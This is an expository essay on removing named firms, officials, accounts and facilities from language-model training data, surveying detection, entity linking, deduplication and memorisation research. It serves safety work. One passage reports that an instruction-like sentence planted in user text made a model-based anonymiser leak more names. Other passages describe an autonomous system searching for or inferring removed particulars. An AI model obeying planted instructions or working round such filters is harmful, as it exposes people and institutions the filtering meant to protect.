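# Filtering named entities and operational particulars from AI training data

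## The proposal and the privacy methods it borrows

Training-data filtering removes or alters text before a language model learns from it. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, its training corpus, much of which developers collect from the public web. Developers already filter out spam, adult content, repeated pages and some personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that can single out a living person, such as a name, an email address or an account number.

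One proposal in AI safety would apply the same tools to institutions. Before training, a developer would remove particulars, meaning facts tied to one identifiable firm, official, account or facility. The developer would keep the general knowledge of economics, law and engineering that explains how such things work. The resulting model could explain how a water company pays for a new main, but it would contain no facts about any actual water company. The purpose is to limit what an AI system could do to real institutions, whether it acts by itself or for someone who misuses it.

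### How a model picks up facts

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it predicts. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the model learns the patterns of language during pretraining along with "basic facts about the world". The procedure doesn't separate the two, so a model learns to finish "The capital of France is" in the same way it learns grammar.

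A model seldom learns a fact from seeing it once. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into a training run and found that knowledge built up through many small updates, which decayed unless the fact appeared again. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured the effect of repetition on real text. They trained twelve small models, the largest with a billion weights, on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had marked the mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages in which the subject of the question and its answer appeared together. The models got about 66% of the questions right when the pair appeared together often, and 7.4% overall. Larger models did better on the frequent pairs but hardly better on the rare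 ones. Explicit naming also seemed to help. Among frequent facts, the passages spelled out both names slightly more often for the facts the model got right.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found much the same in continued pretraining, where a developer trains an existing model on more text. How often an entity had appeared before was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned anything new about it, and the model never learned some rare entities at all. A filter may therefore not have to catch every mention to keep a fact out. The experiments used small models, though, so they don't establish a safe number of mentions for a much larger one.

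Closed-book recall means answering from a model's weights alone, with no supporting text. Using a fact supplied in the prompt is a different ability, and a model can have one without the other. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training matched pairs of models on the same text, except that for one model in each pair they first replaced the names their software could find with placeholders such as PERSON184. In the largest run, on 20 billion tokens, the ordinary model correctly answered 33.8% of closed-book questions on LAMA, a standard set of factual prompts, while its counterpart answered 3.7%. When the relevant information was supplied, the ordinary model scored 38.9% and its counterpart 45.6%. Part of the closed-book drop comes from the test set-up, because the researchers also put placeholders into the questions, and a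 question about where PERSON184 was born gives a model nothing to recall. They report that the pattern held when they varied this step.

### What would go and what would stay

An invented passage makes the proposal concrete:

> Alder Water supplies the town from its Quarry Road pumping station. Maria Tench, who manages the station, approves repairs there, and Alder Water pays the contractors from account 4471-0932. Demand peaks in the early morning. A second pump has to start before the peak, or pressure in the mains will fall.

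Alder Water is a firm, the Quarry Road pumping station is a facility, and 4471-0932 is an account. Maria Tench is an official, which here means anyone who holds a post in a public or private body. The links between them are also particulars, such as the fact that Tench approves the repairs at Quarry Road or that the contractors are paid from that account. The passage's last two sentences are ordinary water engineering and would stay. The general lesson in the middle, that a station manager can approve repairs, would also stay, and a reader could still learn it if the names were replaced with ORG1, FACILITY1 and PERSON1.

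The argument for removal is that acting on a particular institution requires specific facts about it. Someone who wanted to divert Alder Water's payments, or to talk its staff into stopping a pump, would need to know who can approve the step and which account is involved. A textbook on utilities contains neither. A model trained without such facts would have to get them from an outside source, and an operator can log or refuse a search query or a database request, whereas recall from the weights leaves no such trace. By this argument, removal is useful even if the model can later obtain the facts, because it has to request them first.

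The best experimental support comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents on dual-use biology out of a corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remainder. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. This protection lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood. Other teams had found that filtering out toxic text gave no such protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a tendency like toxicity needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. Tench's role at Quarry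 Road is a precise fact, but it is much less certain that the facts about a firm come from a small share of the documents.

The main objection is that a capable system does not need to have memorised the particulars, because it can look them up or work them out. O'Brien and colleagues encountered the first problem when they gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. They add that where a search tool can find the dangerous fact, a person could have used the tool without the model, so the model contributes little. That reply has some force for human misuse but very little for a system that acts by itself, because the system can search for what the filter removed. Inference is even harder to prevent. A model trained on how water companies organise themselves can infer that Quarry Road has a manager, and could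 identify that person from a few repair notices with the same signature.

The strength of the objection depends largely on what the model can access. It is close to decisive for a model with an open web browser, at least for anything published. If the operator confines the model to approved sources, the filter still offers some protection, provided that the particulars can't be inferred from the remaining text.

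Safety researchers have mostly filtered training data by topic. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to remove harmful information from pretraining data and had then trained models from scratch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing medical content token by token as a test case and reports that the method worked better on larger models. In text about Alder Water, a topic filter would delete the information about pumps and pressure, whereas the proposal would keep the hydraulics and delete the information about the company. This makes the proposal closer to what privacy engineers do.

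### What developers do about personal information

As late as 2023, in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues described privacy filtering of training corpora as relatively unexplored. They classified personal information by type and risk, looked for the riskiest kinds in two widely used corpora, and found shortcomings in the tools then available.

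The most detailed recent account from a large developer is an August 2025 document (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI describes first excluding sources such as sites that aggregate personal data, then removing duplicate content, and then using a tool called Privacy Filter to mask the remaining personal information. The tool is supposed to distinguish between a private individual's contact details, an official business address and a famous scientist's biography.

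In April 2026 OpenAI publicly released a version of Privacy Filter. It marks text with eight labels: private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's worked example, the tool removes the sender's and recipient's names, the launch date, a project file number, an email address and a phone number from an email about a product launch, and leaves the surrounding sentences in place. Such a tool ought to catch 4471-0932 in the Alder Water passage. It might or might not catch Tench, because a station manager named in her professional role may not count as a private person. It has no label for Alder Water or for the pumping station. OpenAI says developers can retrain the tool for other policies, so the missing labels are a choice and someone could add them.

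OpenAI deliberately treats private individuals differently from public figures. Its stated goal is "for models to learn about the world, not about private individuals". *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, an OpenAI help page from 2026, adds that models may learn from personal information in order to recognise public figures and well-known entities. The proposal would remove much of what OpenAI wants its models to learn about the world.

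Other developers describe less. Anthropic writes that its training material will incidentally contain names, contact information and work or biographical details. Its listed steps for making a model less likely to reproduce training text include deduplication (removing repeated text) and randomising certain sequences, but it describes no step that removes names. The company Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it removed duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorisation and scrubbed sensitive PII from all the pretraining data of Beam, a model with about 500 billion weights. Two smaller reports give more detail about the strings involved. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes replacing mainly email addresses and phone numbers with typed placeholders in the corpora the developer collected itself, so that the surrounding text stays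 usable. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, adds bank account and credit card numbers.

All this comes from what developers choose to publish. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 releases whose weights are public but whose data and code mostly are not, ten gave enough detail about how the developer had processed the data, and six about the specific techniques. A low mark shows only that the documentation is poor, so some companies may scrub more than they say. Still, every filter that these documents describe in any detail looks for contact details, numbers and private names, and none looks for the names of firms or facilities.

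### Why institutions are a different target

Private details tend to be rare in a corpus and incidental to the text that contains them. Removing a phone number from the foot of an email takes almost nothing from the email. Firms and officials, by contrast, appear often, in public texts that are about them. A real counterpart of Alder Water would appear in its own annual reports, its regulator's rulings, tenders and years of local news. Gottesman and colleagues found that this pattern, many passages with the names spelled out, produces strong recall. Deduplication removes little of this text because the news stories are all different. Filtering the company out of an article about it may also remove most of the article's content.

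The four kinds differ in how closely they resemble PII. An account number is the closest, since it is a rare string with a regular form that privacy tools already search for. Tench, a living person whose name appears because of her job, falls somewhere in between. Firms and large facilities resemble PII least, although a minor pumping station may be as obscure as any private citizen.

Privacy scrubbing and the proposal also differ in purpose. Scrubbing protects a person from anyone who reads the text or later extracts it from a model. It succeeds if those people cannot get the detail, so OpenAI can count trained refusals among its privacy safeguards. The model may know an address as long as it declines to give it. The proposal aims to keep the model itself ignorant, which refusals cannot do, because a model that declines to discuss Quarry Road can still use what it knows about the place when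 it acts.

The proposal also treats public information differently. A privacy filter can reasonably leave in the details a company prints on its own letterhead, since publishing them there harms nobody. Under this proposal, those details count as a leak like any other. The party that might piece the clues together is the model, which can combine them with everything else it has learned.

### Four tests, and the experiment that is missing

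A filter of this kind has to pass four tests. The detection test is whether software can find the particulars, including indirect references such as "the company" three sentences after its name. The residual inference test is what the model can still work out from the remaining text. It may infer a fact from hints scattered across many documents that don't state it, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. The usefulness test is whether the model still does the work people want from it, which for a customer of Alder Water might include answering a question about Alder Water. The re-identification test is whether the model can work out which entity a scrubbed text is about. Re-identification recovers the entity's identity, while residual inference recovers particulars about it. A model might identify Alder Water behind ORG1 without inferring its account number, or infer how an unnamed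 utility handles payments without identifying the utility.

Nobody appears to have run the proposed experiment. A limited search, with two queries to a preprint archive and one to the web, found no study that removed institutional particulars from training data to limit what a model can do to institutions. The closest study is by Cohen and colleagues, who removed all kinds of names so that models would rely on the evidence they were given. Their benchmarks test models on answering questions and checking claims, but not on trying to affect an organisation. They also concede that some knowledge leaks through descriptions, such as when a text identifies a president by number and birthplace.

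*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) is a closer match in method. The researchers removed chosen entities from a Persian corpus at three levels of severity to test whether a model could still answer questions about them in Persian using what it had learned from English text. For a control corpus, they deleted sentences at random but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or object from the test facts. Comparing the results with this control separates the effect of losing particular facts from the effect of having less text. A trial of the proposal would need a similar control.

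## Finding firms, officials, accounts and facilities in a corpus

A developer who wants to keep Alder Water out of a model first has to find every mention of it in the corpus. Trillions of tokens are too many for people to read, so the developer needs software suited to the type of information. Pattern matching suits account numbers. Named-entity recognition (NER), which marks the names in a text and labels each by type, suits firms and people. Finding descriptions such as "the town's only pumping station" requires a language model. To collect everything about one firm, the developer also needs entity linking, which matches the firm's different names to the same entity.

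Researchers score these tools on precision, recall and F1. If the strings a tool should mark are called targets, precision is the share of marked strings that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that the tool marked. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. The Alder Water passage has five targets: the two uses of "Alder Water", the name of the pumping station, Maria Tench and the account number. If a tool marks six strings and four of them are targets, its precision is 4/6, or 67%, its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its F1 is 73%. Recall matters most for this proposal, because a missed name goes into the training data. Low precision matters too, because every false alarm removes text that the developer meant to keep.

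### Account numbers

A pattern describes the shape of a string, so "four digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches 4471-0932 but also "1914-1918" and many part numbers. Some kinds of number include a checksum, which helps reject these false matches. An International Bank Account Number (IBAN), for example, has two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, and only about one random string in 97 passes.

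Subramani and colleagues measured the difference a checksum makes on C4, a corpus of about 365 million web pages. They ran a set of plain patterns and Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines patterns with an NER model, then checked 200 detections of each type by hand. For IBANs, Presidio had a precision of 98.5%, while a pattern without the checksum had 7.5%. For US bank account numbers, which are 8 to 17 digits long, Presidio's precision was 0.5%, or one correct detection in 200. It marked about 7.1 million strings in C4 as US account numbers, of which about 36,000 were real at that rate. The others were book numbers, article numbers and the like. Alder Water's account number, eight digits with no checksum, is closer to the American case. Such numbers also appear in web text without a name attached. Of the 100 pages with the most detections, five were logs of bank transactions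 that gave an account number but no name.

Subramani and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody had labelled the strings that both methods missed. Newer benchmarks measure it, but their results vary widely. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.5% for rules that find bank card numbers and for those that find Russian company registration numbers, and 88% for Russian taxpayer numbers. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio on invented sentences and found that it caught 90% of card numbers in tidy text and 70% in messy text, where odd spacing broke the patterns. In *PIIBench* (2026), which pools several sources, Presidio found none of 23 card numbers. That benchmark accepts a detection only if the boundaries and the type both match exactly, which is stricter than a filter needs. Still, a developer would be unwise to rely on a published figure without testing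 the patterns on their own corpus.

### Firms, people and facilities

An NER tagger labels each token in a sentence, using the words on both sides as evidence. It learns from hand-labelled text, so it can find only the entity types used in that text. CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled news, has four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. OntoNotes, a larger collection, has 18, including facility. A tagger with the four-type set would label the Quarry Road pumping station as a location, just as it would a town, so a filter built on it could not remove facilities and keep towns.

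The best taggers make few errors on these collections. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained eight open language models to label names. The best reached an F1 of 93.9% on CoNLL and 91.3% on OntoNotes, about level with older specialised taggers. But two systems with the same F1 can differ greatly as filters. On CoNLL, omitted names made up 45.5% of one older tagger's errors, compared with 13.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, whose most common error was giving a name the wrong type. If a filter removes firms, people and facilities alike, a wrong type does little harm, but an omitted name stays in the data. The Llama model's advantage as a filter is therefore larger than the F1 scores suggest.

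An average score over all entity types is a poor guide to performance on facilities, which are rare in most labelled text and hard even for people to label. *Introducing RONEC* (2019) reports that four annotators working on a Romanian corpus agreed on fewer than 40% of facilities and products in the first round. Agreement was still under 70% after they revised their guidelines, and the team considered dropping both types. *Universal NER* (2023), a multilingual project, found lower agreement on organisations and locations than on persons, partly because the same thing can be both. A restaurant is a location when someone eats there and an organisation when it hires a chef. Similarly, Quarry Road is a location to a contractor driving there and an organisation to Tench's job applicants. A tagger trained on inconsistent labels will be inconsistent too, and any score for facilities is less reliable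 because it is measured against labels with the same problem.

Taggers tend to score lower on organisations than on persons. In *MariNER* (2025), a test on historical Brazilian Portuguese, the best tagger had an average F1 of 92.2%, but no tagger scored above 64.0% on organisations. In *YoNER* (2026), a test on Yoruba text, a leading model scored 83% on persons and 66% on organisations in Wikipedia articles, and 66% and 57% in blogs. Taggers have far more modern English text to learn from, so these results are better evidence of which entities are harder to tag than of the scores a developer should expect in English.

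Few studies report separate scores for facilities in English, and the results for similar categories are not encouraging. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, cite recall on clinical records of 97% for names but 80% for care unit numbers, which identify part of a hospital much as "Quarry Road" identifies part of a water company. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that the open-source tagger spaCy still detected 95% of persons in messy text, while its recall for locations fell from 73% to 46%. Some common tools do not detect facilities at all. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that Presidio's detection scope excludes both organisations and facilities. It found 206 organisations in 1,124 user queries but only six facilities, far too few to tell how well its own detector handles them.

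Accuracy also depends on the kind of document. Much of what a corpus contains about a pumping station would be tenders, inspection reports and repair notices, which are very different from the news that taggers are trained on. On aviation maintenance records, *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) recorded a recall of 16% for Flair, another open-source tagger, in a version trained on OntoNotes. Part of the shortfall may come from what the annotators chose to count as an entity, but a 90% score on news still shouldn't be assumed to hold for technical paperwork.

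### Uncommon and ambiguous names

A tagger that has never seen "Tench", the name of a fish, used for a person or firm must rely on context to recognise that "Tench was out on Friday" is about an employee. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with some 12,000 real but unusual human names, each one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The researchers put the names into short passages that would make sense with either reading and gave the passages to twelve language models, Flair and a commercial tool.

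Nearly all the systems recognised common American first names almost perfectly. GPT-5's recall fell from 97% to 59% on unusual names that resembled an organisation's, and to 12% on those that resembled a mineral's. Flair, a much smaller and older kind of system, scored 83% and 41%. When models misclassified the organisation-like names, they usually labelled them as organisations, which is harmless if the filter removes both people's and organisations' names. They often failed to mark the mineral-like names at all. Newer generations of models generally had better recall, so the best models of late 2026 probably miss fewer names.

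The test was deliberately hard, and 204 untrained volunteers identified only about two-thirds of the unusual names. It left out any name that exactly matches a non-human thing, so a name like "Tench", which is also a fish, could be even harder to identify. For organisation-like names, recall generally rose with the number of search results for the name, so minor officials, who have few results, are likely to be missed more often.

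When Pham and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to look out for odd names and showed it one example, its recall on organisation-like names rose from 59% to 91%. They call this impractical for a privacy tool, because the names that will cause errors aren't known in advance. But a developer who already has a list of the firms and officials to remove could put those names in the instructions.

Unlike simpler taggers, language models can mistake the text they process for an instruction. Pham and colleagues also tested Clio, a system Anthropic uses to summarise conversations without names. When they added a sentence to the user's text asking to keep a certain term intact, the share of summaries that leaked an unusual name rose from about 4% to 18%. Web pages contain many sentences that read like instructions, so a developer would have to test for this before using a language model to filter a corpus.

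### What 87% recall leaves behind

The only measurement from a training corpus built for a similar purpose comes from Cohen and colleagues, who replaced names with placeholders before training. They used Flair's 18-type tagger, which scores 90% F1 on OntoNotes, and then read 50 randomly chosen documents to see what it had missed. They estimated its recall at about 87%, which means about 130 of every 1,000 mentions stay in the text. Fifty documents are a small sample, and recall on any one kind of text could be well above or below 87%.

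If an entity has 20 mentions in the corpus and the tagger has an independent 13% chance of missing each one, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.87^20, or about 6%. On average, it misses 2.6 mentions. The chance of complete removal is about 50% with five mentions and below one in a million with 100. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20, the tagger would need a recall of 99.7%, which no system in the evaluations above comes close to for names in general.

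However, misses are not independent. A tagger recognises a name by its spelling, capital letters and likeness to names in its training data, and these are the same each time the name appears. If it misses "Tench" in one repair notice, it will probably miss it in the next notice with the same format. Zafar and Nowaczyk saw this with invented town names such as "Kellieborough", which their systems almost never found. Context makes some difference. Most of the models that Pham and colleagues tested gave different answers in different passages for at least 10% of the unusual names.

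A tagger with 87% recall misses 260 mentions in a corpus that names 100 entities 20 times each, but the effect depends heavily on how those misses are distributed. If they are independent, about six entities disappear completely and most of the others keep between one and four mentions. If the tagger always finds 87 of the names and never finds the other 13, then 87 entities disappear and 13 keep all 20 mentions. Real taggers fall somewhere in between. Since a model learns facts mainly through repetition, a few stray mentions may teach it very little, but filtering does not protect an entity that keeps all its mentions.

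The unprotected entities would mostly be obscure. Cohen and colleagues say that the names their tagger missed were more likely to be rare, and they argue that rare names account for only a small part of what a model knows about entities. That argument is fair for their purpose, which was to make models rely on supplied evidence in general, but it is much weaker here. A national bank's name is easy to find, but the names of a town's pumping station and its manager are rare, and someone would need them to interfere with the town's water.

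Even if a model seldom learns rare facts, it may learn facts about names the tagger misses, because a name that is rare in the tagger's training data can appear hundreds of times in one town's council minutes. Low counts are not perfectly safe either. Gottesman and colleagues found that a model with a billion weights learned about 8% of the facts whose two names had appeared together only one to ten times in a stretch of training. A developer testing such a filter should therefore count how many mentions of each protected entity survive and focus on the worst cases, which would not show up in a single recall figure for the whole corpus.

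Running several detectors and removing whatever any of them marks would catch more mentions. If one detector misses 13% of mentions, another misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 2.6%. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining detectors because pattern-based tools, taggers and language models tend to fail on different inputs. But none of their three systems could reliably find the invented town names, so the gain for rare names is likely to be smaller than this calculation suggests.

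Each added detector also adds false alarms. In tests on legal and medical text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 64% to 67% but a precision of only 25% to 27%, so about three in four of its marks were wrong by the benchmark's labels. Some of those marks may have been correct under a broader definition of personal details. *GLiNER Guard* notes that SPY, a public benchmark for the same two fields, labels only the details of a text's own author, so a tool loses precision when it marks anyone else's. For a fairer comparison, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) sets every detector to raise false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary chat text and then compares their recall. For the proposal, the ordinary text should include engineering and law, where a tagger may well mistake the names in standard terms, such as the Darcy–Weisbach equation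 in water engineering, for references to people.

### Descriptions, pronouns and dates

Even a perfect tagger would leave much of the information about Alder Water in place, because a text can refer to something without naming it. After the tagger removes the names, the passage still contains "the station" and "its". A later sentence might begin "She signs off repairs on Fridays", which states a fact about Tench without naming her. Linking such words to what they refer to is a separate task called coreference resolution. Cohen and colleagues left it out, so their method gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders.

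A description can also identify a single entity, as "the only pumping station on the north bank" might. Lukas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no publicly available NER tool marked such descriptions. An 18-type tagger does label dates and amounts, but the labels don't show which ones are identifying. "In March" identifies nobody, but "fined £2.3 million on 14 March 2019" probably identifies one company. Cohen and colleagues kept all dates and numbers so that the text would stay coherent, and removing them all would ruin a textbook on pump design.

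Language models are the only detectors so far that can attempt this work. A developer can instruct one to mark every phrase that refers to a particular organisation, person or site, however it is worded. The best evidence for this ability comes from personal data. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes details that the writer has disguised or given only in part. Presidio found 2% of the partial mentions and 7% of the disguised ones, while the language models handled partial mentions more reliably. On the most sensitive types of information, Presidio's recall was 7%, GPT-4.1's was 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 77%, so the two language models still missed about a quarter.

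A detector needs information about other pumping stations to determine that a description fits only one. The filter is meant to keep this same information out of the finished model. The developer can use an unfiltered model for detection and keep it in-house, but one starting afresh would need to have that model before it could build a filtered model. Whether a capable reader could still identify an entity after all the marked phrases are removed is more a question of re-identification than of detection.

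### Gathering every mention of one firm

The methods described so far find names of a given type, such as firms. Removing one particular firm also requires knowing that "Alder Water", "AWL" and "the company" refer to it and that "alder" in a gardening column does not. The obvious method is to list the firm's aliases and search for each as a string. In entity linking, a more elaborate method, the software picks candidate entries from a knowledge base for each mention, compares the surrounding text with each candidate's description, and chooses the best match.

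The most detailed example for a training corpus is LMEnt, a copy of English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens long, in which Gottesman and colleagues marked the entities. They started with hyperlinks, because human editors had already connected those words to articles. They then used an entity-linking program to identify names without links. Finally, they used a coreference program to group each name with the phrases and pronouns that refer to the same thing, and gave each group the identity of any member that the earlier steps had identified. In an article about the American footballer Josh Allen, this let them connect "Buffalo" to the Buffalo Bills in one sentence and to the city in another, and connect "the team" to the Bills. They found 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

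They then compared this index with string search on 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each passage mentioned the right entity. The index returned more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. At least 97% of its results stayed correct however many they retrieved. That figure fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included aliases. Adding aliases made string search worse overall because the false matches outweighed the additional true ones. Similarly, a list for Alder Water that included "Alder" would also match pages about alder trees.

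These results show which method finds more mentions, but not how many both methods missed. Wikipedia is also an unusually easy corpus. Entity linking alone, the only option on most web pages, found more correct passages than the full system for only 29% of entities. The more serious obstacle is that LMEnt identifies entities by their entries in Wikidata, a public database, and a minor pumping station is unlikely to have one. The linking program can accept new entries without retraining if someone writes a description of each.

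### The cost over trillions of tokens

Linking and coreference for LMEnt took five days on eight H100 processors, a type of chip common in AI data centres, or 40 processor-days for 3.6 billion tokens. Gottesman and colleagues put the LMEnt corpus at about 0.09% of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model, which implies that OLMo 2 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At the same rate, labelling all of that data would take about 44,000 processor-days, or 44 days on 1,000 processors. A large developer could afford this but would have to repeat the work for each new corpus.

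A language-model detector would cost more to run, and Zafar and Nowaczyk describe their small one as orders of magnitude slower and more expensive than the alternatives. In the formats that worked best for Zhan and colleagues, the model rewrites each sentence with the labels inserted, so labelling a corpus requires generating at least as many tokens as the corpus contains. Developers can reduce the computation by running patterns and alias searches over everything and sending only the matching documents to the slower tools. If one document in 100 matches and documents are of similar length, linking takes about 440 processor-days instead of 44,000. This approach lowers recall, because a page that mentions Alder Water only by description or by an unlisted alias never reaches the better detector.

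### The protected list

Both alias search and entity linking need a list of what to look for. Privacy scrubbing mostly avoids this because it removes whole types of data, such as every phone number, without identifying whose they are. A developer could likewise remove every name, as Cohen and colleagues tried to do. This needs no list, but it removes "World Bank" and "Suez Canal" along with "Quarry Road".

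A narrower filter requires someone to choose the entities. Company registers list firms but seldom their sites or repair managers. Regulators know which pumping stations matter most, but they might reasonably hesitate to send that information to an AI company. Institutions could nominate themselves, which would produce the most accurate aliases and account formats. However, small institutions, whose names software is most likely to miss, are also the least likely to hear that they can nominate themselves.

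A good list would be dangerous if stolen. Each entry needs the entity's names, abbreviations and description, and perhaps the officials who run it. For water or power, that makes the list a directory of targets, better organized than the scattered public pages it came from. Account numbers are easier to protect because the developer can store a hash of each number, a scrambled code computed from it, and compare hashes instead of numbers. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief could hash them all and find the matches unless the hash also depends on a secret key. Hashing works only for exact strings, so it can't protect the descriptions, which an entity-linking program needs in readable form.

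The trained model could also reveal what is on the list. If it can describe every water company in a region except one, the gap suggests that somebody thought that company worth protecting. Removing all the region's water companies would hide the choice but lose more text. The list also goes out of date. When Tench's successor takes over or Alder Water opens another station, the next corpus will contain names missing from the old list.

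## Removing repeated text and limiting memorisation

Deduplication needs no protected list, because it removes repeated text whoever the text is about. Developers already do it to save computing time. Since models learn facts mainly through repetition, it should also weaken their recall of particulars. It works well on text repeated word for word but does little about a fact that many documents state in different words. Differential privacy, a training method with a mathematical guarantee, has a similar weakness.

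### Finding copies and near-copies

Many developers use two methods from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021). One finds passages that recur word for word. It joins the corpus into a single string and sorts every starting position in the string by the text that follows. Identical passages end up next to each other in this sorted list, called a suffix array, so one pass finds them all. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the method deletes the run from one of them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes two alternatives. The developer can drop a document that consists largely of repeated passages, or leave the passages in place without training the model to predict them.

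The other method compares whole documents. It breaks each one into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of distinct n-grams that occur in both documents, and |A ∪ B| is the number that occur in at least one. For example, the notices "Alder Water will repair the pump on Monday" and "Alder Water will repair the pump on Tuesday" each contain six three-word sequences. They share five of the seven distinct sequences, so their similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71. The sentence "A pump repair by Alder Water starts Monday" states the same fact as the first notice but shares none of its three-word sequences, so their similarity is 0.

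Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long, so developers estimate the similarity with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that is effectively random but is the same wherever that n-gram appears. The program records the smallest number for each document. In the example, each of the seven runs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two notices' smallest numbers match only if that run is one of the five they share. The chance of a match is therefore 5/7, the same as the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers, called a signature, and the signatures of similar documents agree in many places.

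Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens and signatures of 9,000 numbers, arranged in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s^20)^450, which is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, about 38% at 0.71 and 0.04% at 0.5. The program then compares the documents in each candidate pair directly. It treats them as duplicates if their edit similarity is above 0.8, a measure that depends on how many changes would turn one into the other.

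### The first experiments on repetition

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 61,000 times in C4, the web corpus described earlier, even though its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. Using exact matching, they marked 7.2% of the tokens in C4 as repeated, and 19.4% of those in a corpus of news articles. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions, and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the original model's output consisted of passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. The models trained on deduplicated data copied only 0.1% to 0.2% of their output in this way, and predicted new text about as well as the original model or better.

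Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. They also sampled two of Lee and colleagues' models a million times each. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced about 1.43 million different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained on a version without exact duplicates reproduced about 68,000.

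Suppose Alder Water puts the same 80-token payment notice, which includes account number 4471-0932, at the foot of 200 web pages. Exact matching would delete 199 copies and make the model far less likely to reproduce the number. However, one copy would remain, and Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough for data such as bank passwords. Exact matching also depends on the words around the number. If 200 invoices each give the number in a different layout, no run of 50 tokens repeats, so the program deletes nothing. Lowering the threshold to the length of an account number would delete ordinary phrases throughout the corpus. Deduplication is therefore most useful as a second check for numbers that pattern matching misses.

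Near-duplicate removal can accidentally protect some facilities while leaving similar ones exposed. Lee and colleagues noticed that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was computer-generated and identical except for the names of places, businesses, products or dates. If a regulator used one template to publish a page on each of forty pumping stations, the program might keep one page and delete the other 39, leaving only one station's details in the training data.

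### Altered copies

Later work found that altered copies of a passage can also strengthen a model's memory of it. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added invented 100-token passages, along with altered versions of each, to the training text of four small models. They then ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's outputs to judge whether a given text was in its training data. They compared the results with those for exact copies and expressed the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact copy's effect.

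A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens changed counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens changed, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Two copies with a few changes could therefore strengthen memorisation more than one exact copy.

Such altered copies are common. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages, each with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. Each passage had roughly 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, estimated from 5% of the corpus. The 50-token rule would catch many of the closest versions but would miss about 2,500 per passage at a distance of 20 edits. Because of how the passages were chosen, these counts don't describe typical text.

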